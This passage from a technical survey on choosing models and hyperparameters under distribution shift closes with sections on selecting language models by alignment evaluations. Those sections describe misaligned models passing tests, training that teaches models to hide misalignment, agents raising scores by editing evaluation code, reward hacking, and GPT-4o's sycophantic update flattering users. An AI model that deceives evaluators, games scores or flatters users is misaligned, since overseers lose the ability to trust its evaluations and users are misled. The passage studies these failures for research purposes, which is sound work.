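because $\mathbb{E}_p[w\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[s]$. The first two terms are averages over source and deployment inputs, so fitting $s$ requires neither labels nor the true ratio.

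The method was tested on two medical datasets, with one patient as the target and the others as sources. One task was to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and the other was to classify blood cells. Both tasks were scored by error, so lower is better.

| Score used for tuning | Parkinson's, mean absolute error | Blood cells, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted pooling | 1.103 | 0.0212 |
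| Ordinary importance weighting | 1.083 | 0.0214 |
| Variance-reduced weighting | 0.405 | 0.0179 |
| Labelled target data | 0.069 | 0.0158 |

Ordinary importance weighting was no better than ignoring the shift, although its estimate is unbiased in theory. The variance-reduced score did better, but the evidence is weak because each dataset had only one target patient and the 0.405 result had a standard error of 0.176. On the Parkinson's data, an older method that searches for settings that work well on average across the sources reached 0.415 without density ratios, but it did badly on the blood cell data.

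After tuning, Nomura and Saito trained the final models on labelled data from the target patient. The experiment therefore tests whether the chosen hyperparameters suit the target, and a model trained without target labels could have a much higher error. Their proof also assumes that the source weights are known. Estimated weights could give more weight to a source in which a configuration happened to make few errors, which would make that configuration's score look too good.

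### Selection scores without labels

Other methods score a model by its behaviour on unlabelled target inputs. Most come from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which models are trained on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared 15 selection scores on 21 shifts between image domains. They trained models with ten sets of hyperparameters for each of six adaptation algorithms and saved 20 checkpoints per model. The table shows the average target accuracy of the models selected using each score, and the score's rank correlation with target accuracy.

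| Selection score | What it measures | Target accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted mutual information | Agreement between clusters of target examples and predicted classes | 66.3% | 0.62 |
| Source accuracy | Accuracy on labelled source validation data | 65.5% | 0.50 |
| Entropy | Confidence of predictions on the target | 62.1% | 0.30 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity of source and target features | 51.6% | 0.30 |
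| Soft neighbourhood density | How closely target examples cluster | 34.5% | −0.15 |
| Oracle | Accuracy on labelled target data | 69.9% | – |

The best label-free score gained 0.7 points over source accuracy, about a sixth of the oracle's gain, although chance inflates the oracle's figure, as in the smartphone study. Training without adaptation reached 63.5% when selected by source accuracy, so adaptation with a bad selection score was much worse than no adaptation. The scores that measure clustering included both the best score in the comparison and the worst, which had a correlation of −0.60, so a plausible reason for using a score is not evidence that it works.

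Soft neighbourhood density looked promising when *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) introduced it, but it did less well in the later comparison. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that its own scores agreed well with target accuracy in most cases, and that tuning with them beat manual settings for four adaptation methods. These results deserve some caution because they also come from tests by the scores' designers.

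Earlier evaluation work, including *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), was also discouraging. According to Ericsson and colleagues, it found that differences between selection scores were large compared with those between adaptation algorithms, and that no score correlated strongly with accuracy. Some individual algorithms were exceptions. For one, source validation accuracy had an average weighted rank correlation of 0.87 with target accuracy over 18 tasks.

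These scores offer little protection against a confound. A rule that predicts the label from the background alone can make fully confident predictions. It divides the deployment cases evenly between the two classes, and its predictions match any clustering by background. It could therefore do well on entropy, class balance and cluster agreement while its accuracy is 50%. Ericsson and colleagues also warn that adapting a model when its source data are no longer available can fail badly, and that existing scores do not reliably prevent this.

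### Deciding which cases to label

*Tune it the Right Way* suggests that using a small set of target labels may be reasonable for methods that are hard to tune without them. The simplest way to choose which cases to label is to draw them at random from deployment. Their average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss.

Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, instead look for the cases whose labels would most improve a stated goal. The goal $G$ might be the loss on a set of target inputs. Retraining a model for every candidate would take too long, so their method, GOIMDA, approximates the improvement from adding input $x$ to the training data:

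$$I(x) = \nabla_\theta G^{\top} H^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ for the curvature of the training loss. The expectation is over the labels $x$ might have, and the method approximates it with an ensemble of models. An input gets a high value if training on it should move the weights in a direction that improves the goal, especially a direction the existing data do little to determine. In experiments on image and text classification, GOIMDA needed substantially fewer labels than methods that choose inputs by the model's uncertainty.

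GOIMDA selects data for training, and when the target data are unlabelled, its goal assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. The cases it selects are not a random sample of deployment data, so their unweighted average loss would be a biased validation score. Yao and colleagues also apply the method to hyperparameter tuning, with configurations in place of inputs and their scores in place of labels. This can reduce the number of configurations that need training, but it does not correct scores from mismatched validation data.

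### Tuning on a small shifted set

In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether labelled data from one shifted distribution can help a search find settings that work on others. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, using data from the source distribution. The search scored configurations on a small validation set from a shifted distribution, and they tested on other distributions that the search never used.

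The search space was unusually broad. It covered the weights of all nine losses and regularisers in the training objective, as well as the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. On the two main datasets, the search tested 500 configurations with 1,000 validation examples. Each trial ran for only ten training steps, and a full training run then used the best settings. On most benchmarks, the search added at most 5% to the compute needed for ordinary fine-tuning.

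One of these datasets was iWildCam, which contains photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras. The training, validation and test cameras were in different places. The table shows the average F1 score over the species. FLYP, the strongest earlier method here, fine-tunes CLIP with the loss used to pretrain it.

| Method | Source cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 |
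| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| AutoFT, validated on source cameras | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoFT, validated on other cameras | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| AutoFT, settings learned on satellite images | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| AutoFT, separate settings for each layer | 47.8 | 34.6 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in their validation data. Switching from source to shifted data gained 2.5 points on new cameras and lost 1.3 on the source cameras. Choi and colleagues tuned the earlier methods on source data, so part of AutoFT's lead comes from its extra labels. With source validation, AutoFT was only 0.2 points ahead of FLYP. The comparison would be fairer if FLYP could also use the 1,000 shifted examples.

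The last two rows show limits to the method. Settings learned on satellite images helped little on animal images, so a developer would need to repeat the search for each task. Tuning every layer separately worked worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which Choi and colleagues attribute to overfitting the small validation set. Cawley and Talbot's more flexible classifier had the same problem. But the settings did transfer between model sizes. Loss weights learned on a smaller CLIP model helped a larger one reach 52.0 on new cameras, compared with 46.0 for FLYP.

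The benefit of shifted validation data was much less clear on CIFAR-10. AutoFT reached 95.1% on two newer versions of the dataset when it used 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images for validation. With four shifted validation sets, it reached between 94.5% and 95.5%. Two of these results were better and two were worse, but most of the differences were within the margins of error. These test sets differ only slightly from CIFAR-10, so ordinary validation may already have been good enough.

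### Whether the gain reaches other shifts

The new cameras in iWildCam differ from the validation cameras, but the kind of shift is the same. A harder test used artificially corrupted ImageNet images for validation and five other ImageNet variants for testing. AutoFT averaged 61.5%, compared with 60.2% for FLYP and 54.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of the lead over FLYP came from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. AutoFT gained 4.8 points there and between 0.1 and 1.0 on the other four variants. The original CLIP model, without fine-tuning, still beat AutoFT on two of the five. On one of these, a set of artistic renderings, CLIP scored 77.7% and AutoFT 72.4%. Tuning on one shift can therefore help with others, but the gain varies a lot and is hard to predict.

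Choi and colleagues explain the general idea with a small simulation. In some dimensions, the training data disagree with the pretrained model, but the validation data do not. The search therefore selects settings that give the training data less weight in those dimensions. These settings should also suit a new distribution that agrees with the pretrained model there. If the new distribution resembles the training data instead, the same settings discard useful information.

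### How many labels are enough

On iWildCam, tuning with 200 validation examples gave a score of 37.2 on new cameras, compared with 38.3 for 1,000 examples and 37.8 for 10,000. The small drop between 1,000 and 10,000 is probably noise, but labels beyond the first 1,000 clearly did not help with the number and length of trials fixed.

The number of labels a developer needs depends mainly on how much the configurations differ in deployment performance. A and B differ by 20.5 points. If their errors are independent within each kind of case, a search that scores both on 20 random deployment cases picks A about 5% of the time. With 50 cases, it picks A less than 1% of the time. A few dozen labels can therefore prevent the worst mistake in the worked example.

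Choosing between good configurations takes far more labelled cases. If two models have accuracies of about 89%, differ by one point and make independent errors, a developer would need about 5,300 cases to pick the better one 95% of the time. About 1,350 are enough if one model is right and the other wrong on only 5% of cases, which is more realistic for two versions of the same network. Excluding Colored MNIST, oracle selection in DomainBed improved accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, so a small labelled set would often fail to achieve that gain.

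A developer with few labels can use source validation to eliminate configurations that do not work, then compare a handful of the rest on deployment cases. This shortlist should include configurations that differ in ways likely to matter after the shift, such as model type or training length. Choosing only those with the top source scores may exclude configurations, such as B, that avoid a confound.

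### Reusing the labelled data

Once a search has used labelled deployment data, its best score on those data is too optimistic. In the master's thesis *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Delft University of Technology), Fregonara (2026) measured this effect by tuning directly on the test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small dataset based on handwritten digits. Scores were inflated, but often only slightly compared with other sources of noise. In many cases, tuning on the test set selected the same model as tuning on the validation set, and the ranking of models did not change.

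Srinivasan (2026), in *What Does LOL Measure?*, found a much larger effect in low-light image enhancement, where a model produces a well-lit version of a dark photograph. Scores are in decibels, and a two-decibel gain corresponds to about 37% less squared error. One standard dataset, LOLv2-Real, uses images 1 to 689 for training and 690 to 789 for testing. The well-lit pictures used as labels are 14% darker in the test set than in the training set, while the inputs show no comparable difference.

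Srinivasan trained a network on these data and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 iterations. In the two runs, choosing the checkpoint on the test set instead of held-out training data raised the test score by 0.92 and 2.03 decibels. Both times, the checkpoint with the best test score came at 2,000 iterations, when the network's outputs were still too dark. The checkpoint with the best score on the held-out data came at 10,000 or 11,000 iterations and scored about 3 decibels higher on those data than the early one.

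Three runs on an older dataset, LOL-v1, had an inflation of only 0.08 to 0.16 decibels, although its test labels also differ from its training labels. The test labels are about 1.5 times as saturated as another version of the same pictures, which matches the training labels. The inflation was probably small because the checkpoints differed much more in brightness than in saturation, so none of them suited the shifted labels particularly well. The experiment used one architecture and five runs, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

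Shift can also change which method looks best. HVI-CIDNet, a published enhancement method, came with a setting that darkens its outputs on LOLv2-Real to 80% of their original brightness. This setting raised its score from 20.56 to 23.89 decibels and moved it from last to first of three methods. The best brightness factor was also 0.80 on the test images, but it was 1.02 on the training images. Srinivasan does not know how the developers chose the setting.

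The Delft result therefore should not reassure developers whose test data differ from their training data. Tuning on the test set mostly fits noise on CIFAR-10, where validation and test data are alike, but on LOLv2-Real it also fits a systematic difference between them. If deployment requires darker pictures, the early checkpoint is the better choice, and much of its advantage should remain on new images of the same kind. But if the test images only happen to be darker, the higher score is not evidence of better performance in use.

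In either case, the developer needs labelled deployment cases that the search has not used. With 1,000 labels, for example, a developer could tune on 700 and keep 300 for one final measurement. B's accuracy of 89% would have a standard error of 1.8 points. If the developer looks at the result and resumes tuning, the 300 cases become part of the validation data, and the developer needs new cases for the next final measurement.

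## Selecting language models by alignment evaluations

For a language model, good performance in deployment also depends on behaviour that is hard to label, such as whether it deceives users, flatters them or works around its instructions. Alignment evaluations try to measure such behaviour before release. Developers can use the results as a validation score when they choose between checkpoints or training recipes (combinations of data, training objective and hyperparameters). A search can go wrong by keeping a model that passes the evaluation but isn't aligned, meaning that it doesn't behave in deployment as its developers intend.

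### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of the recipes a developer might try produce aligned models, and that the test is right 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. Out of 1,000 recipes, 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability 50%. In terms of odds,

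$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = 9 \times \frac{1}{9} = 1.$$

A second test of the same accuracy can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Tests passed | Aligned models left | Misaligned models left | Probability of alignment |
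|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, with the same errors | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, where half of the remaining misaligned models pass again | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Adding more questions of the same kind to an alignment evaluation reduces noise but not the mismatch between the evaluation and deployment. Two tests by the same team, with similar prompts and the same grading model, probably share many of the errors caused by this mismatch.

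The result also depends on how common aligned models are. If only 1% of recipes produce them, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%. A pass on the more accurate test would raise it to 8%.

In practice, the developer doesn't know this base rate, and the recipes are rarely independent draws. Successive runs often differ in only a few hyperparameters and rest on the same ideas. Suppose that either 20% of a family of recipes work or none do, with equal probability. The average base rate is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it is aligned with probability 50%. But if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the probability is only 19%, because the failures suggest that no recipe in the family works.

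### Selecting with a test and training against it

A developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Some alignment researchers argue that this is far worse than using the test for selection. They assume that every misaligned model that fails is a small change in weights away from a misaligned model that passes. Training can then remove the penalty without making the model aligned. If all misaligned models end up passing, a pass is no longer evidence of alignment, and the probability of alignment falls back to 10%. Discarding failed models and drawing new recipes at random doesn't adjust any model's weights to make it pass, so the probability stays at 50%.

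Critics reply that ordinary training already rewards many proxies for alignment, and that the training text may include examples of a test's questions. Adding one more proxy can also increase the share of aligned models, especially early in training, when a model may not yet be able to fake the right answers. This raises the base rate in the formula but lowers the value of a pass, and the result depends on their product. If the penalty made the test useless, the developer would do better than the 50% from selection if the share of aligned models rose to 60%, but worse if it rose only to 30%.

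Selecting models this way is also expensive, because only 18% of models pass in the example, so the developer has to train 5.6 on average to get one that does. A developer who can afford only one large run has an 82% chance of getting a model that fails. The developer could instead use the test on small, cheap runs to find out which recipes work, then train the large model with the best one. This relies on results from weaker models carrying over to stronger ones.

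The argument for selection is convincing if the developer draws a fresh recipe after each failure, but in most searches developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

### Revising recipes after a failure

Revising a failed recipe can fix the problem or hide it from the test. For example, if we ignore the few aligned models that fail by mistake, a revision might fix the model in 10% of cases and produce a misaligned model that passes in another 40%. Half of all revisions would then pass, compared with 18% of fresh recipes, so the developer would seem to be making faster progress. But only one in five of the models that pass after a revision would be aligned.

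A new recipe is as likely to produce an aligned model that passes as a misaligned one that passes (9% each). If revising a failed recipe hides problems more often than it fixes them, a model that passes after revision is therefore more likely to be misaligned than one that passes from a new recipe. How often revision does each depends partly on what the developer sees. Knowing only that the model failed gives the developer little help in fixing problems or hiding them. Seeing the failed answers can help the developer find the cause, but it also makes it easy to add training examples that resemble the test.

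Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, warn that repeated safety training can overfit to the evaluations that developers use to find failures, and may teach a model to hide its misalignment. They give this as a reason for their work but do not test it.

A test that played no part in the revisions would still be informative. If 20% of the revised models that pass are aligned, passing a fresh test that is 90% accurate would raise a model's probability of being aligned to 69%. This assumes that the revisions did not also teach the models to pass the fresh test.

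### Research agents that tune against a score

AI agents can now run this cycle of testing and revision themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an agent that edits a training script, trains a model, asks for its validation result and decides what to try next. Many rounds of this can lead to overtuning.

A standard counting argument shows that limited feedback restricts how much an agent can overfit the validation data. If each answer is only pass or fail, 20 queries can produce at most $2^{20}$ (about a million) sequences of answers. An agent whose random choices are fixed in advance can therefore end up with at most that many different models. With 10,000 independent validation cases, there is a 95% chance that none of these models has a true accuracy more than 2.9 percentage points below its validation accuracy. This bound accounts for sampling noise in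 the validation data but not for differences between validation and deployment data.

In practice, agents have lost a good deal of performance at the final selection. Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al. (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle machine learning competitions. Choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers. For comparison, the best combination of search strategy and editing operations in Toledo et al. raised the medal rate on a smaller version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. As with other oracle results, chance inflates the gain of 9 to 13 points.

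The later paper, by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, asks where this gap comes from. In the earlier set-up, agents split the data and reported their own validation scores. The new protocol takes that out of their hands:

1. Before the search, split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. Use the same split for every candidate, and hide the labels of the last two parts from the agents.
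3. Score every candidate in a separate environment, and give the agents only the score on the search part.
4. When the search ends, choose the submission by its score on the part that the search never used.

The table shows the average position on the competition leaderboards, where 100 means first place.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
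| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Two more days of search brought no improvement with self-reported scores, but results kept improving with the hidden evaluation. After 24 hours, results with the hidden evaluation were only about 4 points lower than choosing by test score would have given.

Earlier work attributed the decline over long searches to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues disagree, because choosing the submission by the search score worked almost as well as choosing it by the unused data. They attribute the decline to inconsistent evaluation, including lucky splits and programming errors that produced perfect scores. Their comparison supports this for searches of up to 72 hours, although they warn that true overfitting may appear with more compute. The protocol changes several things at once, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributes. It also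 divides the source data at random, so it cannot correct for a shift between those data and deployment.

An agent shouldn't grade its own models in alignment evaluations, because an agent that can edit the evaluation code may raise the score through a bug, intentionally or not.

### When higher scores go with worse behaviour

A pass/fail test limits the effect of a long search. In the first example, trying more fresh recipes makes it more likely that one will pass, but a model that passes is aligned with probability 50% however many recipes the developer tries. If the developer instead selects the model with the highest score, a longer search can keep changing that probability, and can lower it if high-scoring models are more likely to be misaligned.

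Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a result of this kind for choosing between a model's answers. The model gives $k$ independent answers to a prompt, and a procedure keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. Then

$$P(\text{kept answer is misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(S_1, \dots, S_k))\big].$$

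The highest of $k$ scores tends to rise with $k$. So if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the best-scoring answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing $k$ never lowers that probability. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, choosing the best-scoring answer reduces the probability of misalignment or leaves it unchanged. The same proof works for models from independently drawn recipes, with $\eta$ as the probability that a model with a given evaluation score is misaligned.

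Africa and Mani took open models that they had deliberately made misaligned and trained them further on the models' own answers, which most of their methods first selected, filtered or revised. In most cases, $\eta$ was nearly flat. In one test of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, the misalignment rate stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest scores to the highest. Selection alone could not have changed the rate by more than 9 points there, yet some methods changed reward hacking by more than 20 points on average. Training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, often worked as well. Africa and Mani conclude that the overall change in the training data probably mattered more than which answers the methods kept.

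Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, was an exception. The test models readily confirmed wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Training them on one unselected answer per prompt lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points. Keeping the answer the model was most confident in raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. However, Africa and Mani report a significant difference from unselected training for only one method. In Llama models that were already instruction-tuned, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero.

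A developer can estimate $\eta$ before a search by checking a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring models by hand. The sample has to include models that score as high as those the search will reach, because the relation may change at the highest scores.

### Validating on weaker models

Developers often have to choose a method using existing models and then apply it to a stronger one. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when building a system that forecasts misalignment. Given a model and a dataset, the system estimates the probability that training on the data will increase a particular failing, such as deception. One of its inputs is an AI auditor's rating of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. They fitted the system on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using new datasets.

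The choice was between logistic regression and more flexible ways of combining the inputs, such as neural networks. The table shows the AUROC on three kinds of data.

| | Logistic regression | Flexible methods |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, same weaker models | 0.92 | up to 0.95 |
| Leaving out one weaker model at a time | 0.80 | 0.78–0.80 |
| New datasets, stronger models | 0.79 | 0.74–0.77 |

Ordinary validation would have picked a flexible method. Holding out whole models, much as one holds out whole domains, favoured logistic regression, which then did best on the stronger models. Holding out models also gave a far more realistic estimate of how well the system would do. But logistic regression's lead over the best flexible method was tiny, and the test set is so small that chance could account for part of the final difference. The search was for a forecasting method, so the result is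 only indirect evidence about choosing language models.

### From test questions to conversations and tools

Chen and colleagues measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions. In one, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and one of the four possible answers is to agree enthusiastically. Such questions are easy to score, but choosing an answer from a list is different from behaving well in a long conversation.

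They compared both kinds of test after using their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment for all four models, with a tie for one. They then tested one of the four, GPT-4.1, with Petri, a tool that audits behaviour in open-ended conversations. Its misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the filtered data, 0.13 with the full data and 0.21 with a random half. The margins of error for the filtered and full data overlapped, so the Petri results neither confirmed nor contradicted the choice one would have made from the multiple-choice questions.

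The gap may be wider for models that act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Suppose that 300 of the 900 misaligned models in the first example behave well in chat and misbehave only when they use tools. A chat test would pass about 270 of them, along with 60 of the other misaligned models and 90 aligned ones, so a model that passes would have a 21% chance of being aligned. Even a perfect chat test would raise this only to 25%, because it cannot distinguish those 300 models from the aligned ones. A test that uses tools could be more useful than further chat questions, even if it is less accurate.

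### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a selection process with several tests, most of which had favoured the update.

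The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial involved real ChatGPT users, so mismatched inputs are unlikely to be the main explanation. The problem was that the score measured users' approval, which alone does not distinguish answers that help them from answers that agree with them. The update had also introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such ratings were among the measures that OpenAI normally used in these trials. If training had pushed the model towards agreeable answers that users rate highly, a trial scored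 partly by ratings would tend to favour the same answers. The training reward and the trial score shared an error, like the two tests in the table that fail on the same models.

OpenAI had tested many changes separately before combining them in one model, and this may also have contributed. According to OpenAI's early assessment, changes that looked beneficial individually may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tuning one hyperparameter at a time carries the same risk, because separate tests cannot show how the changes interact.

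OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. The first measure addresses a failure OpenAI now knows about. The second gives more weight to expert testers, whose errors probably differ from those of user ratings. How much weight their doubts deserve depends on how often they have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine, which a single case cannot show.
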